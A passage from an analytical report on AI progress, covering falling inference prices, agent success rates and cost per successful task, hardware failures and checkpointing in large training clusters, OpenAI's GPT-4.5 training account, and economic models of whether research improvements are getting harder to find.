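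The last two rows come from Zhu (2026), *The Price of Intelligence*, which fits the posted prices of hundreds of models to their estimated capability, as statisticians do for computers, to estimate how the price of a given capability changes. Most studies instead follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Zhu's method covers the whole market, but it measures price per token, so it leaves out any saving from models that need fewer tokens for the same job. Zhu finds that the price of a given capability fell by about 40% a year, whereas individual models' own prices barely fell from month to month. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, when new models came on sale, and the index did not fall at all from January to July 2026.

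An earlier version of the paper also reported a fall in the price per completed task, but Zhu has withdrawn that result. The data on tokens per task came from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier. The estimates range from a steep fall to a steep rise, so they neither support nor contradict the 13-fold figure.

Zhu's test of the capability scale matters for every measure of progress. Removing six benchmarks that showed signs of having leaked into training data left the ranking of models practically unchanged (correlation 0.998). But the estimated annual fall in price shrank from 40–59% to about 30%, and in two of three variants the data became consistent with no fall at all. The cost of a step depends on the distances between models, which are therefore much less certain than their order.

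When prices fall, tasks that are too expensive for an agent become affordable after a delay. Suppose an agent first performs a task at three times the human cost, as o3 nearly did on Ord's figures. If the price then falls 10-fold a year, it matches the human cost in about six months, and at 5-fold a year in about eight. Whether the delay grows depends on whether the ratio of agent cost to human cost is rising at the frontier, which Ord and Greenblatt dispute. If frontier agents always arrive at three times the human cost, the delay stays constant and affordable agents improve as fast as frontier ones. But if the ratio triples every year while prices fall 10-fold, the delay grows by nearly six months a year, and affordable agents take almost a year and a half to match each year of frontier progress.

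### Paying for failed attempts

The costs so far have been per attempt, but a customer needs a success. METR's note gives a formula from Erol and colleagues for what they call the cost of a pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. An agent that charges $10 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $40 per success on average, as long as each new attempt has the same chance as the last.

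This makes it important how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

*P* = 0.5^(*t* / *h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time and *h* is the 50% horizon. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks, about 6% of four-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. A long task might behave like this if it consists of many subtasks and failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

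The table applies the formula to an agent that has a one-hour horizon and costs $10 per human hour of work attempted, compared with an engineer who costs $120 an hour. The other columns use the logistic curve that METR fits, with β = 1, and the Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task.

| Task length | Constant rate: success | Cost per success | Weibull, shape 0.6: success | Cost per success | METR's curve: success | Cost per success | Engineer |
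|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | $20 | 50% | $20 | 50% | $20 | $120 |
| 2 hours | 25% | $80 | 35% | $57 | 33% | $60 | $240 |
| 4 hours | 6% | $640 | 20% | $197 | 20% | $200 | $480 |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | $20,480 | 9% | $894 | 11% | $720 | $960 |

For one fixed agent, each doubling of task length is harder than the last. With a constant failure rate, the cost per success multiplies by 4, then 8, then 32. With the Weibull curve it multiplies by 2.9, 3.4 and 4.5, and with METR's curve by 3, 3.3 and 3.6, a multiplier that never exceeds 4. A constant failure rate also limits the benefit of cheaper inference. The agent is cheaper than the engineer on tasks of up to 3.6 hours, and cutting its price tenfold extends that to 6.9 hours, slightly less than doubling its horizon would.

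METR's original data already departed somewhat from a constant failure rate. A constant rate implies an 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that it was 4 to 6 times shorter. Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with the Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant, less than 1 if it falls during a task and more than 1 if it rises. Every model had a value below 1, and the leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9. The value for people was about 0.37, so someone who gets through the early part of a task rarely fails later. Larger models had lower failure rates overall, but their shape parameters were no closer to the human value.

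The Weibull curve fitted no better than METR's, and each did better on seven of the fourteen models. They agree closely for middling success rates but differ at the extremes. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February 2026 that the constant hazard rate was probably wrong. Agents do better than he had thought on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. He also noted that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve than on METR's, and that the data aren't enough to determine which is right. A business that needs an agent to fail only once in a hundred tries therefore has very little idea how long a task it can give the agent.

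A failure rate that falls over time across a set of tasks doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through any one of them. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each task. Its overall success rate is 45% at one hour, 36% at two and 25% at four, whereas a single constant failure rate would give 45%, 20% and 4%. The overall failure rate falls because the agent fails early on most of the harder tasks, so the tasks still in progress are mostly the easier ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of the kind Hamilton and METR fit, however precise, can rule out a failure rate that rises during each task.

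Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate failures due to the task from failures due to chance. Zhao reanalysed METR's individual runs and found no evidence that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, it appeared to rise. This result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and it disappeared in METR's newer data when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. A rising rate could also mean only that long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which counts an agent's steps instead of human minutes, also concludes that failures become more frequent as a task goes on.

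The average success rate is a poor guide to the cost of retrying, because success varies between tasks. GPT-5 succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which would suggest two attempts per success if the rate were the same on every task. But its results were mixed on only about a third of those tasks, and retrying would recover some of that third. On the tasks that GPT-5 never solved, the cost per success has no upper limit because more spending produces no successes, which is consistent with Cunningham's wall.

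Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. If an engineer spends a fifth of the task's length reviewing each attempt, the review costs $24 per human hour of work, more than twice the cost of running the agent in the table. On the Weibull curve, this cuts the longest task on which the agent is worth using from 8.4 hours to 2.7, and the limit would be only about 4.1 hours even if running the agent cost nothing. Automatic tests remove much of the review cost in programming, but cheaper inference can do little to reduce it for work that a person has to judge.

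## System complexity: whether larger training systems are disproportionately harder to run

The cost of a training run depends on how many chip-hours it uses, including hours when the chips are idle. If the chips do useful work for 97% of a run, the run costs about 3% more than it would with no idle time. At 80% it costs 25% more, and at 44% it costs 2.3 times as much. If chips in larger systems are idle for a larger share of the time, ten times the chips deliver less than ten times the training, and difficulty could rise by more than the steady multiple the scaling laws predict.

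### Why one fault can stop thousands of chips

Developers usually train a large model synchronously, with all the chips working in step. Each chip processes its share of the text and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then exchange and add up these results, and all apply the same update before starting the next training step.

Every chip in a training run has to wait for the slowest one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, reports that a single slow chip can hold up thousands of others, and that the fault often looks like a slow network. A chip that fails altogether can stop the whole job. The system then has to replace the failed machine, load the latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and the state of training) and repeat the work done since. This also happens on small clusters.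 *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 chips in which hardware problems occurred almost every week and one failed chip meant restarting the entire job.

Chips working in step also strain the power supply. When all of Llama 3's chips paused or restarted together, for example to save a checkpoint, the data centre's power use could swing by tens of megawatts within moments. Meta describes this as a continuing problem for larger models.

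If parts fail independently, the failure rate grows in proportion to the number of parts. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates from Meta's data that an H100 chip fails about once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips has a failure every two days, a cluster of 100,000 every half hour, and a cluster of a million every three minutes.

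### How often to save

A developer can limit the work lost in each failure by saving more often, but saving takes time too. Suppose the system saves its progress after every *t* minutes of training, each save holds up training for *d* minutes, and failures come every *M* minutes on average. For each minute of useful training, saving costs *d*/*t* minutes. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys *t*/2 minutes of work on average, and failures therefore cost *t*/(2*M*). The total loss is

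*L* = *d*/*t* + *t*/(2*M*)

Saving less often shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The loss is lowest when *t* = √(2*dM*), where the two terms are equal and

*L* = √(2*d*/*M*)

Engineers call this the Young/Daly rule, after John Young and John Daly, who derived versions of it for earlier computers.

Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every 3.1 hours. If saving took a minute, the best interval between saves would be about 19 minutes, and saving and redoing lost work would add about 10% to the length of the run. With ten times as many chips, failures would come every 19 minutes and the added time would be at least about 33%, so a run that needed 30 days of useful training would take 40. If saving also became ten times faster, the added time would stay at 10%, because it depends only on the ratio of the time a save takes to the average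 time between failures.

| Chips | Time between failures | Added time, one-minute save | Same, exact formula | Added time, 2.5-second save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| 163,840 | 19 minutes | 33% | 35% | 7% |
| 1.6 million | 1.9 minutes | 104% | 121% | 21% |

The simple rule assumes at most one failure between two saves, which becomes unreliable when failures are about as frequent as saves. The fourth column uses an exact formula, derived by Epoch AI, that allows for several failed attempts in a row. The simple rule is nearly right for the first two rows and too optimistic for the third.

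The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that Meta could save Llama 3's state in about 2.5 seconds. This gives a loss of about 2%, well below the 10% maximum implied by Meta's reported useful time of over 90%. But neither formula includes restart time. Epoch AI roughly estimates that loading Llama 3's saved state took about five minutes, which adds another 2.7%. With ten times the chips, the loss from saving and repeated work rises about threefold, but the loss from five-minute restarts rises tenfold, to 27%. If restarts also take longer on a larger cluster, the loss rises even faster.

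### Failure rates from 1,000 chips to 100,000

Meta has published enough about its training jobs to show whether failures have grown as fast as the number of chips. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites Meta's records for OPT-175B, an earlier model, which had over 40 interruptions in two weeks. *TrainMover* (2024) gives an average for Meta jobs on 1,024 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) covers two larger systems. For those two, the table assumes the usual eight chips per server.

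| Meta job | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption | Useful time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | Under 8.4 hours | Under 8,300 | |
| 1,024-chip jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,100 | |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 | Over 90% |
| Later job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | 95–97% |
| Largest system | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 | 44%, or 80% with a new method (calculated) |

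From OPT-175B to the 32,000-chip job, the number of chips rose 32-fold but interruptions became only about three times as frequent. The share of useful time rose between the third row and the fourth, even though the cluster doubled in size. The sources may count interruptions differently, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold gain in reliability per chip.

Some of that gain came from repairs that carry over from one system to the next. Salpekar and colleagues report that faulty computation in the chips fell from the most common cause of interruptions to the fourth, at 7.4% of them, after Meta fixed particular failure modes and removed faulty chips more aggressively. Faults in the chips' memory became the most common cause. The share from connected devices rose from negligible to 18%, partly because of a bug in storage drive firmware.

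The improvement did not carry over to the largest system. At the 32,000-chip job's interruption rate per chip, a 100,000-chip system would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues estimate an interruption every 18. They don't explain the gap, which might reflect newer, less settled machines, a cautious estimate or a real increase in the failure rate per chip.

### Why restarts became the main problem

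Restarting also took longer at 100,000 chips, where Salpekar and colleagues measured about ten minutes for a full restart. If failures come every 18 minutes, only eight are left for training, which gives the 44%. This calculation leaves out any repeated work, so the real figure would be lower.

Finding replacement machines during a restart could take up to five minutes, though keeping spare machines ready shortened this considerably. The time needed to load the saved state hardly grew with scale. But the time needed to reconnect the chips grew disproportionately, from 17 seconds with 16,000 chips to about 200 seconds with 98,000, so six times as many chips took twelve times as long. If failures also become six times as frequent, the share of time lost to reconnecting rises about 70-fold, from roughly 0.15% to 11%.

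To avoid restarting the whole system when a chip fails, Meta divided about 98,000 chips into 12 groups of 8,192, each training a full copy of the model on its own share of the text. If a chip fails, only its group goes offline, and the other 11 keep training. When the group returns, it copies the current state directly from a working group and sends zeros in place of its own results for one step, after which all the groups match again.

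With this method, Salpekar and colleagues put the total stall at three minutes per failure. The system then runs with 11 of its 12 groups for the other seven minutes of the repair, so useful time is (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18, or 80%. (The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, but the result is right for 11/12.) The calculation rests on a single short experiment, in which training stalled for about three minutes when the group failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned. The three-minute total seems to include the effect of two fixes that Meta had made but had not yet tried at full scale. With the measured stalls, useful time is about 72%.

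Dropping and re-adding groups could also harm the model. Meta tested this by training much smaller models on 256 chips and found some fluctuation but no lasting loss of quality. Salpekar and colleagues concede that extrapolating from 256 chips is questionable, but almost no company can afford to repeat a full-scale run for comparison.

### Google's record over three generations

Google's figures for its Gemini models also show a recovery followed by a new decline. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the share of time spent on useful new steps in Google's largest training job rose from 85% to 97%, even though the new run used many more chips. The Gemini team wrote that a high share would have been impossible at that scale with ordinary checkpoints in storage, so it kept spare copies of the model in the chips' memory and resumed training from an intact copy after a failure.

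For the next big increase in scale, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that chips were computing for 93.4% of the run. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. When a part failed, the system continued with fewer chips, at about 97% of full speed, until the part recovered. This reduced each interruption from ten minutes or more to tens of seconds. Half of the lost time went to these reconfigurations, and the other half to rare cases where they didn't work.

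*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares useful time of 93% for Gemini 2.5 with 97% for the first Gemini and calls the two measures similar. However, the 97% counts only useful new training steps, while the 93% also counts steps that were repeated or rolled back while engineers debugged the model. These made up about 4.5% of the steps Gemini 2.5 computed. Excluding them lowers the 93% to about 89%, so useful time went from 85% to 97% to 89% as the runs grew. The drop from 97% to 89% makes each hour of useful training cost about 9% more, which is small compared with a scale-up that multiplies the whole cost several times.

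Other developers report high figures at tens of thousands of chips or fewer. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 97% useful time over three months on 9,600 chips. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) reports 98.48% availability on tens of thousands of accelerators. These are the developers' own numbers, and companies are more likely to write up runs that went well. Useful time also doesn't measure how efficiently the chips calculate while running. MegaScale, an earlier ByteDance system, reached only 55.2% of its 12,288 chips' peak speed, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

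### Errors that give no warning

Some chips produce wrong answers without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. In synchronous training, one chip's wrong result enters the sum that updates every copy of the model, so the error spreads and its source is hard to trace from the sum.

Silent errors are rare on any one chip but happen regularly on a large cluster. The first Gemini team expected one to affect training every week or two. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions (1.4%) to them, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). On Meta's 32,000-chip job, the broader category of silent errors and other numerical faults caused 37 interruptions (5.5%). Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more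 than ten million.

ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find one group of faulty machines, because the error depended on the type of data and didn't recur reliably. Such a search may leave an expensive cluster idle, so Wan and colleagues remove every machine that might be at fault and look for the exact cause later. This takes some healthy machines out of use but lets the others resume training.

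Google has shortened the search for the source of a silent error from many hours to a few minutes. When a step of Gemini 2.5's training looked suspicious, the system immediately reran it and compared the intermediate results on each chip. About 0.25% of steps needed this check, and 6% of the checks found real corruption, so roughly one step in 6,700 was corrupted. Google's newer Ironwood chips also repeat a random sample of their calculations when part of the chip is idle. According to Jouppi and colleagues, this has found defective chips that passed every other test, without slowing computation. The frequency of silent errors has risen with scale, but at Google the time lost to each one has fallen at least as steeply.

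### Whether failures set a limit on size

Epoch AI argues that hardware failures will not limit scaling. With Llama 3's 2.5-second save time, it estimates that a cluster would need about 70 million chips before it failed as often as it could save its progress. If each chip instead copies its state into the memory of four others, a save takes 0.32 seconds and the limit rises to about 560 million chips. A developer with that many chips would train a larger model, which raises the limit to at least 94 billion. Few spare machines would be needed, since even a million-chip cluster that waits a day for each replacement needs fewer than 500 spare eight-chip machines, or 0.4% of the total.

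These limits concern saving, but Meta's difficulty came from restarting, to which the same test applies. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, a ten-minute restart takes as long as the interval between failures on a cluster of 300,000 chips. At the failure rate Meta estimated for its largest system, the threshold is 180,000 chips. By an outsider's guess cited earlier, the largest runs of 2026 use about 200,000 H100 chips or their equivalent, so a developer who restarted everything after each failure would already be close to the point where training stops making progress. With Meta's groups and a three-minute stall, the two thresholds rise to one million and 600,000 chips.

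Epoch AI is probably right that failures impose no fixed ceiling, since it assumed that developers would build the better methods, and Google and Meta have built some of them. It acknowledges that much engineering work remains, but its calculation can't show how much harder that work gets with each increase in size. The calculation assumes that each chip fails at a constant rate and that failures are independent, and it leaves out events such as power cuts and fires that can take down thousands of machines at once.

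Distance is a separate obstacle. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* includes a "latency wall", a limit on speed that comes from unavoidable delays in the computation, among its four main constraints, but not failures. In Meta's network, a message between chips in different buildings takes 30 times as long as one within the same rack. Meta therefore keeps each group of chips within one building and sends only the sums between groups further, because the chips can do other work while those are sent. Google trained both Gemini generations across several data centres in a similar way.

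*Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* is more pessimistic and guesses that the gains from adding chips fall to zero at around a million. It cites communication delays and Amdahl's law, which describes what happens when part of a job can't be divided. If a fraction *f* of the work has to run on one chip after another, *n* chips speed up the job by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *n*)

If *f* is one millionth, a million chips do the work of 500,000, and no number of chips can do the work of more than a million. But the law applies to a job of fixed size, and a developer with more chips usually trains a larger model on more text, which tends to make the indivisible part a smaller share of the work. Testing the guess therefore requires evidence about how *f* changes with scale, and the essay's figure of a million is only rough.

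### Software faults that appear only at scale

A fix for one chip can work for others of the same type, but the software that connects the chips changes during the run. Wan and colleagues counted incidents across 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance over three months, and 17.3% of the incidents were deliberate restarts to change code or data. Engineers make these changes because a large run lasts for months and methods tuned on small tests often run poorly at full size. One 1,000-chip job restarted 28 times in ten days because of both faults and planned changes.

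Each change makes the next fault harder to explain. If a job fails just after a restart, the cause could be the new code or one of the new machines, and both can produce the same symptoms. Of 62 illegal memory accesses on jobs with more than 2,000 chips, 41 came from engineers' code and 21 from the infrastructure. Of 26 jobs that hung, 21 did so because of the infrastructure. A hung job may print nothing for 30 or 60 minutes before it times out, and ByteDance once needed over an hour and a half to trace such a case by hand.

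Small tests can miss rare bugs. Suppose a piece of code has a 1 in 100 million chance of failing each time a chip performs a training step, and each step takes 20 seconds. On 1,000 chips the bug appears about every 23 days, so a week's test would probably miss it. On 100,000 chips it appears about every five and a half hours. Developers can't easily run a longer test at full size, because they want to use the full-size cluster for training.

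Meta partly got around this by simulating a very large system on ordinary processors, which are much easier to obtain. The simulation skips the real arithmetic but runs the surrounding software. It showed that the procedure for agreeing on which groups were healthy would take 9 seconds with 100,000 chips, almost half the length of a training step. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready, and the cluster then matched the prediction. Such tests can't find faults in the code that runs on the AI chips.

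New hardware causes software problems even at modest scale. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that the developers of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, lost 22% of their throughput when they went from 16 machines to 60, and had to retune how they divided the model to recover it. Two smaller fixes, to mismatched number formats and unnecessary padding, each gained about 14%. Faults like these can halve a run's speed without stopping it, so the figures for useful time don't include them.

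Reinforcement learning makes training systems more complex because some chips run the model to produce attempts at tasks while others update it, and each role needs its own way of recovering. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes its system as the first to protect all of these roles against machine failures. Pre-training on thousands of chips began several years earlier, so its reliability figures may be a poor guide to reinforcement learning.

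### How the number of links grows with a team

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, described in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) how coordination gets harder as a team grows. If everyone on a project has to coordinate with everyone else, *n* people have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links between them. Tripling a team from 100 to 300 people increases the links about ninefold, from 4,950 to 44,850, so past a certain size each new person could create more coordination work than useful work.

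The formula gives the worst case, which managers avoid by dividing the work. If 300 people form 30 teams of ten, and only the team leaders coordinate across teams, the number of links falls to 1,785. The formula also applies to a system's parts, and engineers reduce the number of links by keeping parts from interacting. For example, a fault in one of Meta's groups of chips no longer requires the other 11 groups to reconnect.

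Training a model is harder to divide in this way than most software. A change to the model alters how much the chips have to communicate, and the network limits which models are practical, so the people designing the model have to work closely with those building the system. This can take a lot of effort, as it did for OpenAI with GPT-4.5.

### OpenAI's account of training GPT-4.5

In April 2025 OpenAI published a conversation between Sam Altman and three of the people who led the work on GPT-4.5, its largest pre-training run up to then, with roughly ten times the compute of GPT-4. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarises the conversation in machine-made notes, and *GPT 4.5* quotes longer passages with annotations. The conversation is a rare first-hand description of a frontier run, though the speakers had reason to present the project well.

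Work began about two years before the model's release, when the team knew a large new cluster was coming. Preparation took about a year and included several very large trial runs. The model and system teams started designing together six to nine months before the final run. OpenAI still started training with unresolved problems, as it almost always does, because fixing them all first would have delayed the run too long.

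Several of the problems were new. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the team had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough compute, and that it could not have used the same software as for GPT-4. Failures were frequent at first because the hardware was new, but they fell sharply as the team came to understand it. Early in the run, the estimated time to completion was about two years, but it shrank as engineers fixed faults and improved the code during training.

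One bug that took a long time to find crashed the run between once in a hundred steps and once in a thousand, rarely enough that the team could easily have ignored it. They voted on the likely cause, and the right answer got the fewest votes. The fault was in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a software library that much of the AI industry relies on. OpenAI mostly used its own code for such operations and used PyTorch's only in unusual cases, so it was running code that few other users ever reached. Fixing one line solved several problems that had seemed unrelated.

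The GPT-4.5 project occupied hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. When Altman asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 with what the company now knew, Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side, guessed five to ten people. He said OpenAI had used methods from GPT-4.5 to build GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's ability, with a much smaller team than the one that built GPT-4.

### Difficulty that engineers overcome once

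Paino's guess suggests that much of the difficulty was in doing something for the first time. Once engineers have found a bug or written software that survives a failed machine, later teams don't have to repeat the work. Like falling prices, this makes an old step easier to repeat but doesn't show how hard the next one will be.

OpenAI's account indicates that the next step will take more work. Tootoonchian described the old software as "at the edge of what we could keep up with" on GPT-4.5, and said that another tenfold increase would need fault tolerance designed together with the model. The team expected that someone would eventually train on ten million chips at once, but probably not with all of them synchronized. This agrees with Meta's findings at 100,000 chips, and suggests that developers will have to replace the current training method as well as use more chips.

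Difficulty is hard to plot because methods keep being replaced. A method works well until the cluster outgrows it. Useful time then falls until a new method restores it. Copies in memory replaced storage checkpoints, and groups that fail separately replaced full restarts. Difficulty appears to compound if one compares only the end of one cycle with the start of the next, but it appears almost unchanged if one compares the best moments of each cycle. At those moments, useful time stayed between 89% and 97% at Google and between 90% and 97% on Meta's jobs of 16,000 and 32,000 chips.

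Useful time also leaves out engineers' effort, which may be where the growing difficulty shows up. To test this, we would need to know the person-years spent on each model's first run and the capability each model gained. OpenAI has given a rough size for the GPT-4.5 project but no comparable figure for GPT-3, and even with both figures we would have only one ratio. Release dates are a weak substitute. GPT-4 came out 33 months after GPT-3 with 67 times the compute, or about 18 months for each tenfold increase, and GPT-4.5 followed 23 months later with about ten times the compute of GPT-4. The later tenfold increase took longer, but release dates also depend on when chips arrived and how long OpenAI spent on testing, and a tenfold increase in compute doesn't always produce the same gain in capability.

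Larger systems may not keep needing more people, because part of the work is watching runs and diagnosing faults, which can be automated. Automatic recovery already handled most of this work on Llama 3, where only three of the 419 unexpected interruptions needed significant manual work. OpenAI's agents are also far more reliable at monitoring training runs than at writing code for the systems that serve its models. If that pattern holds, agents will take over routine supervision well before they can design the new methods that each increase in scale has required.

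## Research effort: whether improvements in AI are getting harder to find

Larger training systems need more engineers, and finding better algorithms takes researchers. A company that keeps hiring can reach each step in capability as quickly as the last, so its release dates may not reflect the growing effort each step takes. Economists have measured this kind of effort most carefully in other industries, especially computer chips.

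### Eighteen times the researchers

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown about 35% a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated how much research this took. They divided the total research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers by the average earnings of men with a college degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density grew at about the same rate. Research productivity, here the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year.

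Those 43 years contain about 21 doublings, so on average each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. The start and end points alone can't show whether that percentage rose along the way.

Bloom and colleagues found similar declines elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for seed yields and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease treatments. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms they studied. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth has slowed somewhat.

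### The Jones law of motion

Charles Jones, one of the paper's four authors, proposed a formula for this kind of research in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion:

(1/*A*)(d*A*/d*t*) = *θ* *A*^(−β) *I*^λ

*A* is the level of a technology, such as chip density or the efficiency of a program. The left side is its proportional growth rate, which is 0.35 for chips. *I* is the research input, measured in people, money or experiments, and *θ* is a constant that depends on the units.

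The exponent λ measures how much growth increases when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If λ is 0.5, doubling it multiplies growth by only about 1.4, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β describes how past progress affects further progress. If β is 0, the same team can keep up the same growth rate forever. If β is above 0, a fixed research input produces slower growth as the technology improves, and each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last. At β = 1, successive doublings might take 1, 2, 4 and 8 years.

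If the research input grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually grows steadily too, at *r* = λ/β times that rate. Chip density grew 35% a year while research input grew about 6.8%, so *r* is roughly 5, and each doubling of research effort brought about five doublings of density. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2, which gives the 14% increase per doubling. Ideas for better chips got harder to find, but the returns to research were still very large.

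### When progress can feed itself

The value of *r* matters most if a technology can do its own research. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *I* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), which rises with *A* if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* is above 1.

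Each row of the table has β = 1, so ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three.

| λ | *r* | Years per doubling, fixed research input | Years per doubling, software does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 1.15, 1.32, 1.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 0.76, 0.57, 0.44 |

Falling research productivity therefore doesn't rule out accelerating progress. In the bottom row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about four years, so some other limit would have to slow progress before then.

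*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same comparison with a reproduction number, which measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which research gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement over successive development cycles, and when it is below 1, the effects fade. Progress can still be fast when the number is below 1, for example because a company is spending more. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

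### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues have their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. They used the number of tests per day as the research input and measured efficiency by how much less computing the program needed to play at a given strength. Using 255 data points from 2013 to 2024, they estimated β at 0.48 and λ at 0.39, so *r* is about 0.83. With a fixed number of tests, each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.4 times as long as the last.

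For other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement. In computer vision, for instance, efficiency doubled every 9 months from 2012 to 2022, and they used the number of people publishing papers in the field as the research input.

| Field | Research input | Best estimate of *r* | Uncertainty | Output growth divided by input growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Tests per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
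| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic solvers | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. The chess estimate is about 1.2 standard errors below 1, which is too close to show that the true *r* is below 1.

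Each of the four estimates based on author counts combines a single data point with starting assumptions about λ and β. Those assumptions made both exponents positive, so the estimates could not have shown ideas getting easier to find. Only the chess data directly support the claim that software improvements have become harder to find. Erdil and colleagues call their conclusions tentative.

The last column shows the result of simply dividing the growth rates, as in the estimate of 5 for chips. For chess, this result is nearly three times the more careful estimate, which moves *r* from below 1 to well above 1.

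Besiroglu's earlier dissertation on 93 machine-learning benchmarks reportedly found research productivity falling by 4% to 26% a year. It would halve in 17 years at the slowest rate and in less than three at the fastest, compared with about ten years for chip research.

### Which research counts

The 18-fold figure for chips depends on whose research is included. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the share of each firm's research that matched its share of semiconductor patents, the rise was 8-fold. For Intel alone it was 347-fold, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The alternatives give *r* values between about 2.5 and 7, all above 1, so for chips, whose research is counted affects the size of the decline more than the conclusion.

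For AI, the choice of input measure could reverse the conclusion. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, probably much faster than the number of people publishing on AI. If the relevant input in computer vision grew twice as fast as the number of authors, *r* would fall from 1.44 to about 0.7. Counting people also leaves out the growth in compute for experiments.

When Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom's data on the US economy, they could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, meaning that research input has no effect on productivity growth (*p* = 0.13). The main difficulty is that research input and productivity rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. This made 66 years of data about as useful as three independent data points for separating λ from β.

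Given this result, anyone who infers falling research productivity from these data has to assume beforehand that the researchers caused the growth. The result doesn't show that research has no effect. For chess, the same statistical test gave *p* = 0.004, which is better evidence that the input matters. But developers may test a program more when it seems ready to improve, which would make the effect of testing look larger than it is.

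Research could also produce as many ideas as ever while the economy makes less use of them. A 2025 study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, described in Asterisk magazine, compared US firms' patents with their research spending. The average firm now gets about 50% more patents per research dollar than in 1977, and about three times as many of the patents that later inventions build on. The stock market value of the average patent has fallen, which suggests that firms have more trouble profiting from inventions than making them.

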